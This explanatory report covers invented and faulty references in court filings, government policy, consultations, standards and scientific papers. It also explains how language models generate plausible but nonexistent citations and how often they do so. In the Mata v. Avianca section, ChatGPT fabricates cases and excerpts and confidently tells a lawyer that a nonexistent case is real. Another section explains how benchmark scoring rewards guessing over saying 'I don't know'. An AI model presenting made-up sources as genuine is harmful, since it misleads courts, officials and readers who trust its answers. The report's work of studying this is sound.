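# Invented references in AI-drafted court filings, government policies, public consultations and technical standards

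## What an invented reference is and why official documents depend on references

On 26 April 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft national AI policy because its reference list contained "various fictitious sources", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). He said the "most plausible explanation" was that AI-generated citations had gone into the text without proper verification.

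A reference, or citation, identifies the document that supports a statement and gives enough detail (author, title, journal or court, year) for a reader to find it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write references that have all of these details but match no real document. Such references have turned up in court filings, government papers and scientific articles. False content that a language model states as fact is usually called a hallucination. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) explains that a hallucination differs from a lie because a model has no beliefs and no intent to deceive. People were citing nonexistent works long before chatbots, so the terms below describe what is wrong with a citation without assuming who or what wrote it.

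### Four kinds of faulty reference

Suppose Anna Keller published "Noise Levels in Open-Plan Classrooms" in the *Journal of School Acoustics* in 2015. Her article reports sound measurements from twelve schools and nothing about examinations. The author, article and journal are made up, as are all the examples in this table.

| Kind | What is wrong | Made-up example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
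| Invented reference | The source does not exist | Keller, "Classroom Noise and Examination Results", 2019, which Keller never wrote | A search for the source |
| Misattributed reference | The work or author is real, but the citation gives the wrong title, author, journal, court or date | The 2015 article under the names "Brandt and Keller", with the year 2018 | A comparison with the published record |
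| Unsupported reference | The source is real but does not say what the writer claims | The 2015 article as proof that noise lowers examination marks | Reading the source |
| False quotation | The source is real but does not contain the quoted words | "Noise cost pupils a full grade" (Keller, 2015) | A search of the source's text |

A clerk who knows nothing about acoustics can find out in a few minutes that the 2019 article is invented. The same clerk would accept the claim about examination marks, because the 2015 article cited for it is in the catalogue with the right author, title and year. Only someone who reads and understands that article will notice that it never mentions marks.

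Courts draw similar distinctions. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*, Judge Bush (2026), writing for the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, separated cases that did not exist from cases that lacked the quoted language and cases that did not support the point at issue. He did not count typos and sloppy citations, which carelessness could explain. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal database Lexis plans a slightly finer distinction, between a wholly fictional citation and a fictional case name attached to a real citation number. Both are invented references in the sense used here, but the real number makes the second harder to spot. The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), an English judgment, contains an example of the second. A barrister had cited a case called *El Gendi* under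 the number [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin). No such case exists, but anyone who looked up the number alone would have found a genuine judgment about a charity's liability for business rates.

One bibliography can contain more than one kind of faulty reference. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two entries from a 2025 paper on computing education. The first is an invented reference by the definitions above. It cites "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", a title that Denny and colleagues could not find anywhere in the literature, and gives a starting page in a conference volume where no article starts. The second is a misattributed reference. It has the title of a real paper from 2023 but dates it to 2024 and credits it to three people who did not write it.

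Researchers define fake references differently, which affects their figures. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks the title, authors, identifier, venue and year, and labels a reference fake if any of them conflicts with the record, with some tolerance for name formats and for preprints later published in a journal. Denny and colleagues count a reference only if it contains false information, not if it merely omits something such as the venue. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks only for titles that do not exist. The reference with the real title and three wrong authors therefore counts as fake under the first two definitions but not the third. Percentages from these studies cannot be compared without adjusting for these differences.

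A failed search also does not prove that a source doesn't exist. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used matching software to check 2.2 million citations from computer science conferences and flagged 2,530. Sixteen people then spent about a month searching for the flagged works by hand. They confirmed that 739 citations were faulty, of which 603 were to works that nobody could trace and 136 were to real works with the wrong details. The other 70% or so were sound. Even some of the 603 may refer to internal or restricted papers that outsiders cannot see, as the researchers suspect in at least one case. Databases also contain errors. When Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose author lists seemed not to match the publisher's records, the largest group, 229, were correct in the printed paper but garbled in the publisher's data.

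### What a reference does in four official settings

In court, lawyers cite authority, meaning sources that the judge is entitled or bound to rely on, such as statutes and earlier judgments. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a higher court's ruling on the same point generally binds the judge, while a ruling from elsewhere may persuade. The *El Gendi* citation shows why this matters. The Housing Act 1996 provides that a council "may" house a homeless applicant while it reviews its decision. The barrister wrote that the Act "requires" the council to do so, and cited *El Gendi* as a High Court ruling that failure to provide the housing was a breach of statutory duty. If the case had existed, a judge's ruling would have supported her reading of the Act.

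She argued that the legal principles were sound and that other, genuine cases supported them, and compared the error to putting the wrong label on a tin with the right product inside. The High Court of Justice replied that this "entirely misses the point", and Judge Bush likewise refused to accept that genuine authority for a proposition cancels the harm of a fake one. The analogy has some force where a judge can easily find the right case. But courts, as Bush noted, rely on the parties to frame the issues, and a judge who has to search for the authority a lawyer should have cited is doing that lawyer's work.

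The references in a government decision show the evidence for it, though the decision rarely needs them to be legally valid in the way a legal argument needs authority. If a ministry proposes that hospitals test their diagnostic software once a year instead of once a month, it might cite a study of how quickly such software loses accuracy. A member of parliament or an auditor can then open the study and check whether it covered the same sort of software. If the reference is invented, there is no study to check, and the reader cannot tell whether the ministry had real evidence and described it badly or had none.

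In a public consultation, a government body publishes a proposal and invites comments before a deadline. Much of the evidence comes from companies, charities and private citizens. An official who reads that a rule would double the costs of small clinics usually cannot test the claim before the deadline. A reference to a published survey lets the official see who asked the question, how many clinics answered and who paid for the work, and decide how much weight to give the claim. Without the reference, the official has only the word of an interested party. An invented reference is worse than none, because it gives the claim the weight of a study that nobody carried out.

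References in technical standards can carry obligations. A standard specifies how a product or process must work, and it often cites rules from another standard instead of repeating them. *Document Down-Ref Clarifications* (Bush and Narten, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of reference in the documents that define how the internet works. An informative reference only gives background, which is all the reader loses if it is invented. A normative reference names a document that an engineer must read to understand or implement the new one, or whose contents are "effectively part of" it. If a normative reference is invented, the standard is incomplete, and engineers who try to comply must either stop or guess what the missing text would have required.

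### Trust in the author, and what reviewers check

In all four settings, the reader assumes that the author looked at the source. English judges have said that courts can do justice only if they can trust the honesty of the lawyers before them "without question", a phrase the High Court of Justice adopted from an earlier ruling. Lawyers extend the same trust to one another. The law centre that hired the barrister in the homelessness case did not make a practice of checking the citations of the specialists it instructed, and its chief executive said it had not occurred to him that one of them would rely on cases that did not exist.

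The best measurements of this habit come from academic publishing. Xu and colleagues surveyed computing researchers and received 94 usable answers. Of the 30 who answered as peer reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected an invented one in a paper they reviewed. As authors, 39 of the 94 admitted to pasting in citation records without checking them. Reviewers skip thorough checks because they have limited time, a paper may have 30 to 50 references, and journals ask them to judge the method and the argument.

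Thirty reviewers are a small sample, but Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness in the papers themselves. They followed 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted online before peer review) through to journal publication, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. They also argue that science is close to the best case, because it has excellent indexes and several layers of review, and that less orderly fields probably do worse. That is plausible for policy papers and consultation responses, which seldom go through anything like peer review, though the study did not measure them. It is less clear for litigation, where an opponent has good reason to look up every case.

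### Suspected and confirmed AI use

Chatbots often write the references to sources that turn out not to exist, but blaming one requires evidence because older cases had other causes. Harzing (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, traced a nonexistent article called "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly published in 2000, which nearly 400 papers had cited by 2017. The publisher Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference. In another case, an English barrister went to prison for 12 months for deliberately causing a fake authority to be placed before a court, and was disbarred in 2008.

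Honest mistakes also spread. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a real machine learning paper in 16 conference papers. They traced it to a possible source, the automatic "cite" button on a website that hosts conference submissions.

Evidence that language models invent references is much firmer for large numbers of references than for any single one. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references that they could not match to any real work. They treated the share before language models came into wide use as the normal level of human and database error, and counted only the excess as hallucinated. The share stayed fairly level until late 2022 and then climbed. They estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 across the four collections of papers they studied, assuming that the trend to August held for the rest of the year. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing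 also had more of the excess. Together with the timing, this makes language models the likely main cause of the increase, but it cannot show whether a particular unmatched reference came from a model or from an author's mistake.

For a single document, the best proof of AI use is an admission or a record of the tool's use. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin, records that the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, had used ChatGPT for their research. The database also includes decisions where the tool is "unidentified" or its use only "implied". Because it covers AI use that is "established or merely alleged", a total drawn from it is not a count of proven cases.

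In many well-known cases, AI use was suspected but not established. In the homelessness case, the barrister denied using AI to prepare her citations, then conceded that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without recognising them. The judges noticed a formulaic prose style and the American spelling "emphasized", which she did not use in her own letters. They thought she had either put in fake citations deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully, but they did not decide which. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit asked the lawyers whether they had used generative AI and got no answer. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) pointed out that the court punished them without finding that AI was the cause. News coverage is often less careful. The South African minister called AI use a plausible explanation, but The Next Web's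 headline, *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*, stated it as fact.

The invented references we know about are also only those that someone caught. The UNC Law Library observes that those caught in court become visible only if a judge then writes about them. Counts of the visible cases also differ. In early June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 in the United States, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 decisions and its rival Westlaw on 797. Some readers also have more reason to check than others. In the homelessness case, the council's solicitor could not find the five cases and brought in a barrister to look again, because his client stood to lose if they were real. Few people who read consultation responses have that much at stake, so the long list of court cases may reflect how closely lawyers read their opponents' filings as much as how often lawyers cite cases that do not exist.

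## How a language model produces a reference that does not exist

A language model writes a reference the way it writes anything else, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far, and the software picks one of the likely ones. The probabilities come from training, in which the model learned to predict the text of a large collection of web pages, books and articles. Unless the model has a search tool, it has no list of real publications to consult, and nothing checks the finished reference against one.

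### Plausible parts, nonexistent whole

In a *Nature* feature, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) annotated a reference to a nonexistent article that an AI model invented during a 2025 study. The supposed article is "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", by J. L. Schleider, M. R. Abel and J. R. Weisz, in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* (2022).

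Nobody recorded the model's probabilities, but it probably produced the reference in the following way. Schleider has published on single-session treatments for teenagers, so that name often appears near those words in the training text and becomes a likely first author. Once the model has produced that name, Schleider's past co-authors, including Abel and Weisz, become likely co-authors here. The title reuses words from the authors' real titles. The journal fits the subject, volume 18 fits 2022, and pages 351–378 fit the volume. The last part is a digital object identifier (DOI), the code that publishers give an article so that readers can find it. This one begins like other DOIs from the same journal but does not lead to an article.

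If a real reference occurs often enough in the training text, the same steps reproduce it correctly, because the true author, title and year are the most likely tokens each time. Real and invented references look the same in style. Frequency also affects which researchers are named in invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers credited in invented references had 68.8% more publications than those credited in comparable real references.

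### Why obscure works are the worst case

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation for errors of this kind. A model rarely makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns it can learn, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can only get it right if the date was in the training text. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

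Their argument relies on facts that occur exactly once in the training text. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses such facts to estimate how much is missing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same sort will be new to the model. A model that imitates the text faithfully will produce birthdays for those people too, and nearly all of these will be false, since only one of 365 dates is right for each person.

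The formal result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of the model's answers that are false, and sr is the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once. E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, the two middle terms total about one percentage point. The last term, δ, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text. It is usually small after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so the error rate is at least roughly sr.

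Hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can escape this bound if δ is large, for instance by always answering "I don't know". *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports a similar experiment, in which a model hallucinated less after researchers deliberately shifted its probabilities towards facts it had learned well.

The argument applies less well to references than to birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which made an earlier version of the argument, pointed out that most articles appear many times in training text, because authors list them on their web pages and several indexes carry them. For such works, there is no statistical reason why a model must invent details. Very recent publications are an exception, since few other pages mention them yet. The paper suggested limited capacity as another possible cause,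 because a model has to store all its information in a fixed set of numbers and the details of one article may be lost.

The measurements fit both explanations. When Xu and colleagues had models write references, the share that were invented rose from about 28% for references dated 2000 to about 99% for those dated 2025, partly because the models' training data ended before the latest papers appeared. The references that models repeated most consistently across runs were to famous papers. A policy writer who asks a model for a recent report on one country's hospitals is therefore asking for the kind of reference that models most often get wrong.

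### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train the model further to give useful answers and measure its progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know"; the tenth may give some. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of naming the right article. A guess scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores nothing, so training for high scores favours guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks include a stated penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the same guess averages −8 points, and answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

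They did not measure how many invented references this way of marking causes. A later experiment shows that declining to answer prevents many invented references, but that the references a model does give still need checking. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of its responses and invented a reference in 10.2%, the lowest share of any model. But of the references it did give, 21.3% were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that rarely declined, invented 13.0%.

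### What retrieval changes and what it leaves

With retrieval, software searches a database or the web and adds the documents it finds to the model's input before the model writes. The model can then copy a source's title and date from the input instead of relying on its training. But it still writes token by token, and unless the design lets it cite only retrieved records, it can miscopy a detail or add a source that the search did not find. For this reason, *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that connecting a model to a database does not solve the problem.

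A language model can copy a reference perfectly and still cite it for a claim it does not support. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024; published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three retrieval tools that legal publishers sell to lawyers: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered their 202 questions before the test so that they could not select the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general legal research questions, 70 concerned differences between courts or changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote a judgment.

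Legal experts then marked each answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the point. To test the marking, another expert graded 48 of the answers without seeing the original marks, and agreed on 85.4%. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on 33%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, did without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low partly because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

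The range of 17% to 33% refers to faulty answers rather than invented references, and most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe involve real cases. Westlaw's tool gave an unsupported reference when it cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. U.S.* for the opposite of what the court held. Lexis+ AI gave a misattributed reference when the researchers asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, and it offered a real case that another judge had decided. Invention was rarer, but Westlaw's tool did describe a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Magesh and colleagues consider the subtler errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

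The researchers ran these tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the results to current products. The figures are better evidence of which errors remain despite retrieval than of how common those errors are today.

General chatbots with web search can also invent a source's web address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the addresses that ten search-enabled systems cited. It counted an address as invented if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Between 3% and 13% met this test, although some may be real pages that the archive missed. Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports,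 did not reliably do better. Google's had the highest rate, 13.3%, and OpenAI's had one of the lowest, 3.5%.

### Measured rates from 2023 to 2026

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Walters and Wilder had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Naddaf and Quill describe a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six reviews on mental-health disorders with 176 references in total. It invented nearly 20% of them, and 45% of the references to real works contained errors.

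More accurate answers did not always come with more reliable references. According to *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 outscored the average senior trainee surgeon on an orthopaedic examination, but a third of its references were invented or misrepresented their source. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* found no significant link between a valid citation and a correct answer in any of the models tested. A reader who recognizes that an answer is correct can therefore infer little about its references.

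Topaz and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far, covering 24,518 responses from 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026. The share of invented references ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, with the highest from Ministral 3B, a very small model. For the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3%. This count is lenient, because any real paper passed, whether or not it supported the passage. Only 31.8% of the 2026 models' responses had every detail right. When a reference was to a real paper, the error was usually in the list of authors. Across all models, among references to real papers with a working identifier, 97.1% had the correct journal but only 51.7% had the correct authors. Typically the model gave the right first author and made up the rest.

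Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, asked one of OpenAI's 2026 models, without retrieval, for 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 papers. They could match 78.3% of the references to real publications when the model was set to use little computation before answering, and 84.8% on a high setting. The share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%, and the rest were possible matches. These results were better than those of the 2026 models on Topaz's passages, possibly because the task left open which works to cite, so GPT-5.5 could cite well-known ones.

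Newer models can also produce more invented references by citing more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares Chinese models from 2025 and 2026, all without internet access. The number of invented references per response rose in every pair of older and newer models, even when the share of references that were invented did not. The researchers guess that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, and that the models keep citing when they have no search tool.

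The closest measurement for models with web search covers whether a reference's details are correct, not whether the reference exists. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full bibliographic record. The models searched in 97.4% of cases, but only 50.9% of the records were entirely correct. Most of the faults were missing or partly correct details, and just 1.8% of all details were made up. The models got 92.7% of details right for highly cited papers but 65.0% for recent ones, so search did not fully compensate for what they lacked from training.

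No published study appears to have tested the same 2026 models on the same task with and without web search, so the number of invented references that search prevents in current models is unknown.

### Invented references in published papers

Published papers contain far fewer invented references than raw model output, since authors find many of their references themselves and remove some of the bad ones. To estimate how many remain, *Nature* and Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software, drew a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, split equally among five large publishers. The software ranked them by how suspicious their references looked, and journalists checked the top 100 by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and 13 were unclear.

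If the same rate held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. Naddaf and Quill call this a rough estimate. It could well be too low, because the software flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked, and large publishers have more resources for screening than small ones.

Another company, GPTZero, checked citations in papers from two leading machine learning conferences. For NeurIPS 2025, *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff confirmed 100 references in 53 of them as probable inventions. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. For ICLR 2026, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions not yet accepted and flagged 9,000 for checking, in about 1,000 manuscripts. The organisers rejected the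 manuscripts with confirmed inventions but would not say how many there were, so the rate at ICLR cannot be compared with that at NeurIPS.

Two further studies allow comparison over time. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched all papers from three computational linguistics conferences for references that match no existing work. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) and Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describe a separate audit, in which Topaz's group examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers. That audit checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so it missed any invented reference without one.

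| Papers | Share with at least one invented reference | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 0.04% in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 | Retraction Watch |
| Computational linguistics conferences | About 0.3% in 2024, 2.6% in 2025 | Sakai and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2025, accepted papers | 1.1% | *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* |
| Five large publishers, 2025 | About 1.6% | Naddaf and Quill |

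The rows differ partly because some teams searched more thoroughly than others, but the rise within each of the first two rows is steep. Denny and colleagues found the same trend on a small scale at a computing education conference, with three confirmed cases in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

Zhao and colleagues estimated that by August 2025, 0.39% of references on the preprint site arXiv were hallucinated, as were 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law, the social sciences and the humanities. SSRN's high rate matters for official documents because policy writers and lawyers draw on those fields. Most of the growth in hallucinated references came from papers in which fewer than a tenth of the references could not be matched to a known publication. A reviewer who checks two or three references in such a paper will probably find that they all exist.

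### From one reference to a whole list

Even a small chance of inventing each reference can make it likely that a long list contains an invented one. Suppose each reference has probability p of being invented, independently of the others. All n references in a list are then real with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 2% and n = 67, that chance is about 74%.

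| Chance that any one reference is invented | List of 10 | List of 30 | List of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 6% | 13% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 74% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 99.9% |

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), all 44 references from ChatGPT Pro 5.5 were correct in every detail, a clear improvement on the mid-2025 models in the same study. But by the formula above, a system that got 5% of its references wrong would still produce a perfect list of 44 about one time in ten, so this result does not rule out an error rate of that size.

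Invented references cluster because the references in a document share an author and a subject, and often come from a single request to a single model. An author who checks one will probably check the rest, and an obscure subject makes every reference more likely to be invented. If the 100 invented references at NeurIPS had fallen at random among 4,841 papers of equal length, about 99 papers would have had at least one, but only 53 did. Topaz and colleagues found a surgical paper in which 18 of 30 references were invented. For a given average rate, clustering means that fewer documents contain invented references than the formula predicts, but the affected documents contain more of them.

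### How an invented reference comes back

Early in 2026 Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the reference. As Naddaf and Quill report, its title resembled the title of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to his preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said that a language model had suggested the citation and that it had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected the citation in March.

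Few invented references name a living author who gets an alert about the citation. Google Scholar builds entries from the reference lists of papers, so a work that does not exist can get its own entry once somebody cites it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. An author who searches for the title may take the entry as confirmation and copy the reference into another paper. Zhao and colleagues themselves accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so their count would have missed any invented reference that several papers had cited.

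They also warn that future models will learn today's invented references, because developers train models on the same open collections of papers. There is little evidence of this so far. In 50 of the 69 passages that Topaz and colleagues used, the missing reference was one they had already identified as invented in a published paper, and the models hardly ever reproduced it. The models' titles had little in common with the published ones, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases, so the models were mostly making up new references. Most invented references may be too rare in the training text for a model to repeat. A model would be more likely to repeat one that hundreds of papers had copied, as happened with Elsevier's made-up formatting example.

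## Court filings: how invented cases get in and what courts do about them

### From prompt to penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and he needed earlier rulings to support that argument.

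Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) reconstructs what Schwartz did next, partly from his chat history. Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts. His firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and its research service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was "a super search engine".

He first told the chatbot to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing under the Convention, and it produced general statements without any cases. He then asked for case law in support, for specific holdings in federal cases and finally for "more cases". Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up". In the prompts that Castel quoted, he asked for supporting rulings as if they existed and never asked whether any court had accepted the argument.

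Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing and submitted it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca, who had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases it cited.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and named seven of them. Castel also searched without success, and in April he ordered LoDuca to file copies. Before LoDuca did so, Schwartz looked for the full text of one case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to find, and that he "just never thought it could be made up."

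LoDuca then filed excerpts of the supposed judgments, which had also come from ChatGPT. The *Varghese* excerpt starts as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Varghese, then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline had turned him away from an overbooked flight. It also cites other cases that do not exist. The volume and page number given for *Varghese* belong to a different judgment. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* found no party of that name in the court's electronic records, which go back to 2010.

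Schwartz admitted on 25 May that the cases came from ChatGPT, after Castel threatened LoDuca with sanctions, the penalties a judge can impose for misconduct in a lawsuit. He attached screenshots in which he had asked the chatbot whether *Varghese* was real. It had replied that the case existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and Lexis.

Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. He imposed the penalty under Rule 11, by which anyone who signs a federal court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, LoDuca because he had checked nothing and Schwartz because he had kept quiet about the case he could not find. If they had owned up when Avianca or the court first questioned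 the cases, he wrote, the record "would look quite different".

### What the Charlotin database counts

On 17 May 2026 Charlotin's database listed 1,455 decisions like the one in *Mata*. By 10 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that downloaded the whole list on 12 October.

Each entry in Charlotin's database is a decision in which a court discussed AI use more than briefly and found, or implied, that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. As an exception, Charlotin also includes some decisions where one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, which he calls a judgement call. A dispute can have more than one entry if the same litigant is caught again.

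The total is therefore not a count of sanctions or of invented references. Many entries concern false quotations or real cases that do not support the point they are cited for. One of the oldest, from Brazil's electoral court in April 2023, concerns a lawyer who filed a fable he wrote with ChatGPT. In another, from Kansas in January 2026, the court gave a warning without establishing whether the brief contained any hallucination. Charlotin's reference checker then found at least two.

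In most entries, AI use is inferred. Of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer that Vaquill examined, 321 list the AI tool as "Implied", 145 list it as "Unidentified", and only 117 name a product. Judges usually infer AI use because a cited case does not exist. By 2026 this is a reasonable inference, but the lawyer could instead have copied the invented reference from someone else's brief.

The total also understates how often people file invented cases, since it includes only those that somebody caught and a judge then wrote about. Charlotin and the people who send him cases will also have missed some of these decisions. Social Science Space pointed out that the 719 cases he had listed by mid-December 2025 were very few compared with the volume of American litigation.

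The database is also a skewed sample, since some opponents check filings more closely than others. It can show what kinds of errors courts see and how they respond, but not what share of filings contain an invented case or whether one group of lawyers is more careless than another.

### Lawyers and people who represent themselves

People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries in the database, or about 59%, by Vaquill's count. The proportion has hardly changed in a year. Riana Pfefferkorn (2025) downloaded the list in October 2025 for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* and found 160 cases involving self-represented people and 114 involving lawyers or their staff.

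People who cannot afford a lawyer can now produce a professional-looking brief with AI, but they may not know that the citations need checking or how to check them. Pfefferkorn calls it a scandal that AI tools have betrayed so many of these people and harmed their cases.

She then read the court orders in the 114 lawyer cases to find out who the lawyers were. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000. The lawyer at fault acted for the plaintiff in 56% of cases and for the defendant in 31%. The rest were bankruptcy, family and other matters where the sides are not clearly plaintiff and defendant. The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT.

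Schwartz's firm fits this description, and his reasons for using ChatGPT suggest why small firms are so common on the list. They often lack time, expensive databases and junior staff to check citations. But Pfefferkorn had no figures for how many filings each kind of firm makes. If small firms file most of the briefs in the courts she looked at, they would make up most of the list without being more careless than large ones. Lawyers at large firms may also use AI just as often, with their firms catching more errors before filing.

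### Government lawyers, judges and an expert witness

Courts give some people's statements more credit than others'. ProPublica describes a presumption that the US government has acted properly, which opponents usually need evidence to overcome. The presumption does not cover whether a citation is accurate, but a judge with hundreds of cases has less reason to suspect a government brief than one from a stranger.

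In 2026 the Justice Department cited a nonexistent case in a dispute over Izzeddin Daghra's detention. An immigration judge had granted him release on a $35,000 bond, but an automatic stay kept him locked up while the government appealed. Daghra asked a federal court in Michigan to let him pay the bond. The department's lawyers answered that courts may not second-guess an immigration judge's bond decision, and cited *Taylor v. Hott*, supposedly a 2018 ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal courts in Michigan.

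Techdirt's *DOJ Now Citing Fake AI-Generated Cases To Keep ICE Detainees Locked Up* (2026) quotes Judge Hala Jarbou's account of her search for *Taylor v. Hott*, a case the government had cited. The page the government gave for the case falls in the middle of a ruling on commercial arbitration. She found neither a Sixth Circuit case of that name nor any federal case containing the words the government had put in quotation marks.

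The judge concluded in July that AI had "likely" produced the citation, though no one admitted it. Law & Crime's *'Nonexistent case law'* reported that she warned the government but imposed no sanction. The citation did not decide the outcome, because the stay had run out and the government had agreed to release Daghra if he paid. But if she had accepted the invented case, she would have had to conclude that she had no power to hear part of his challenge.

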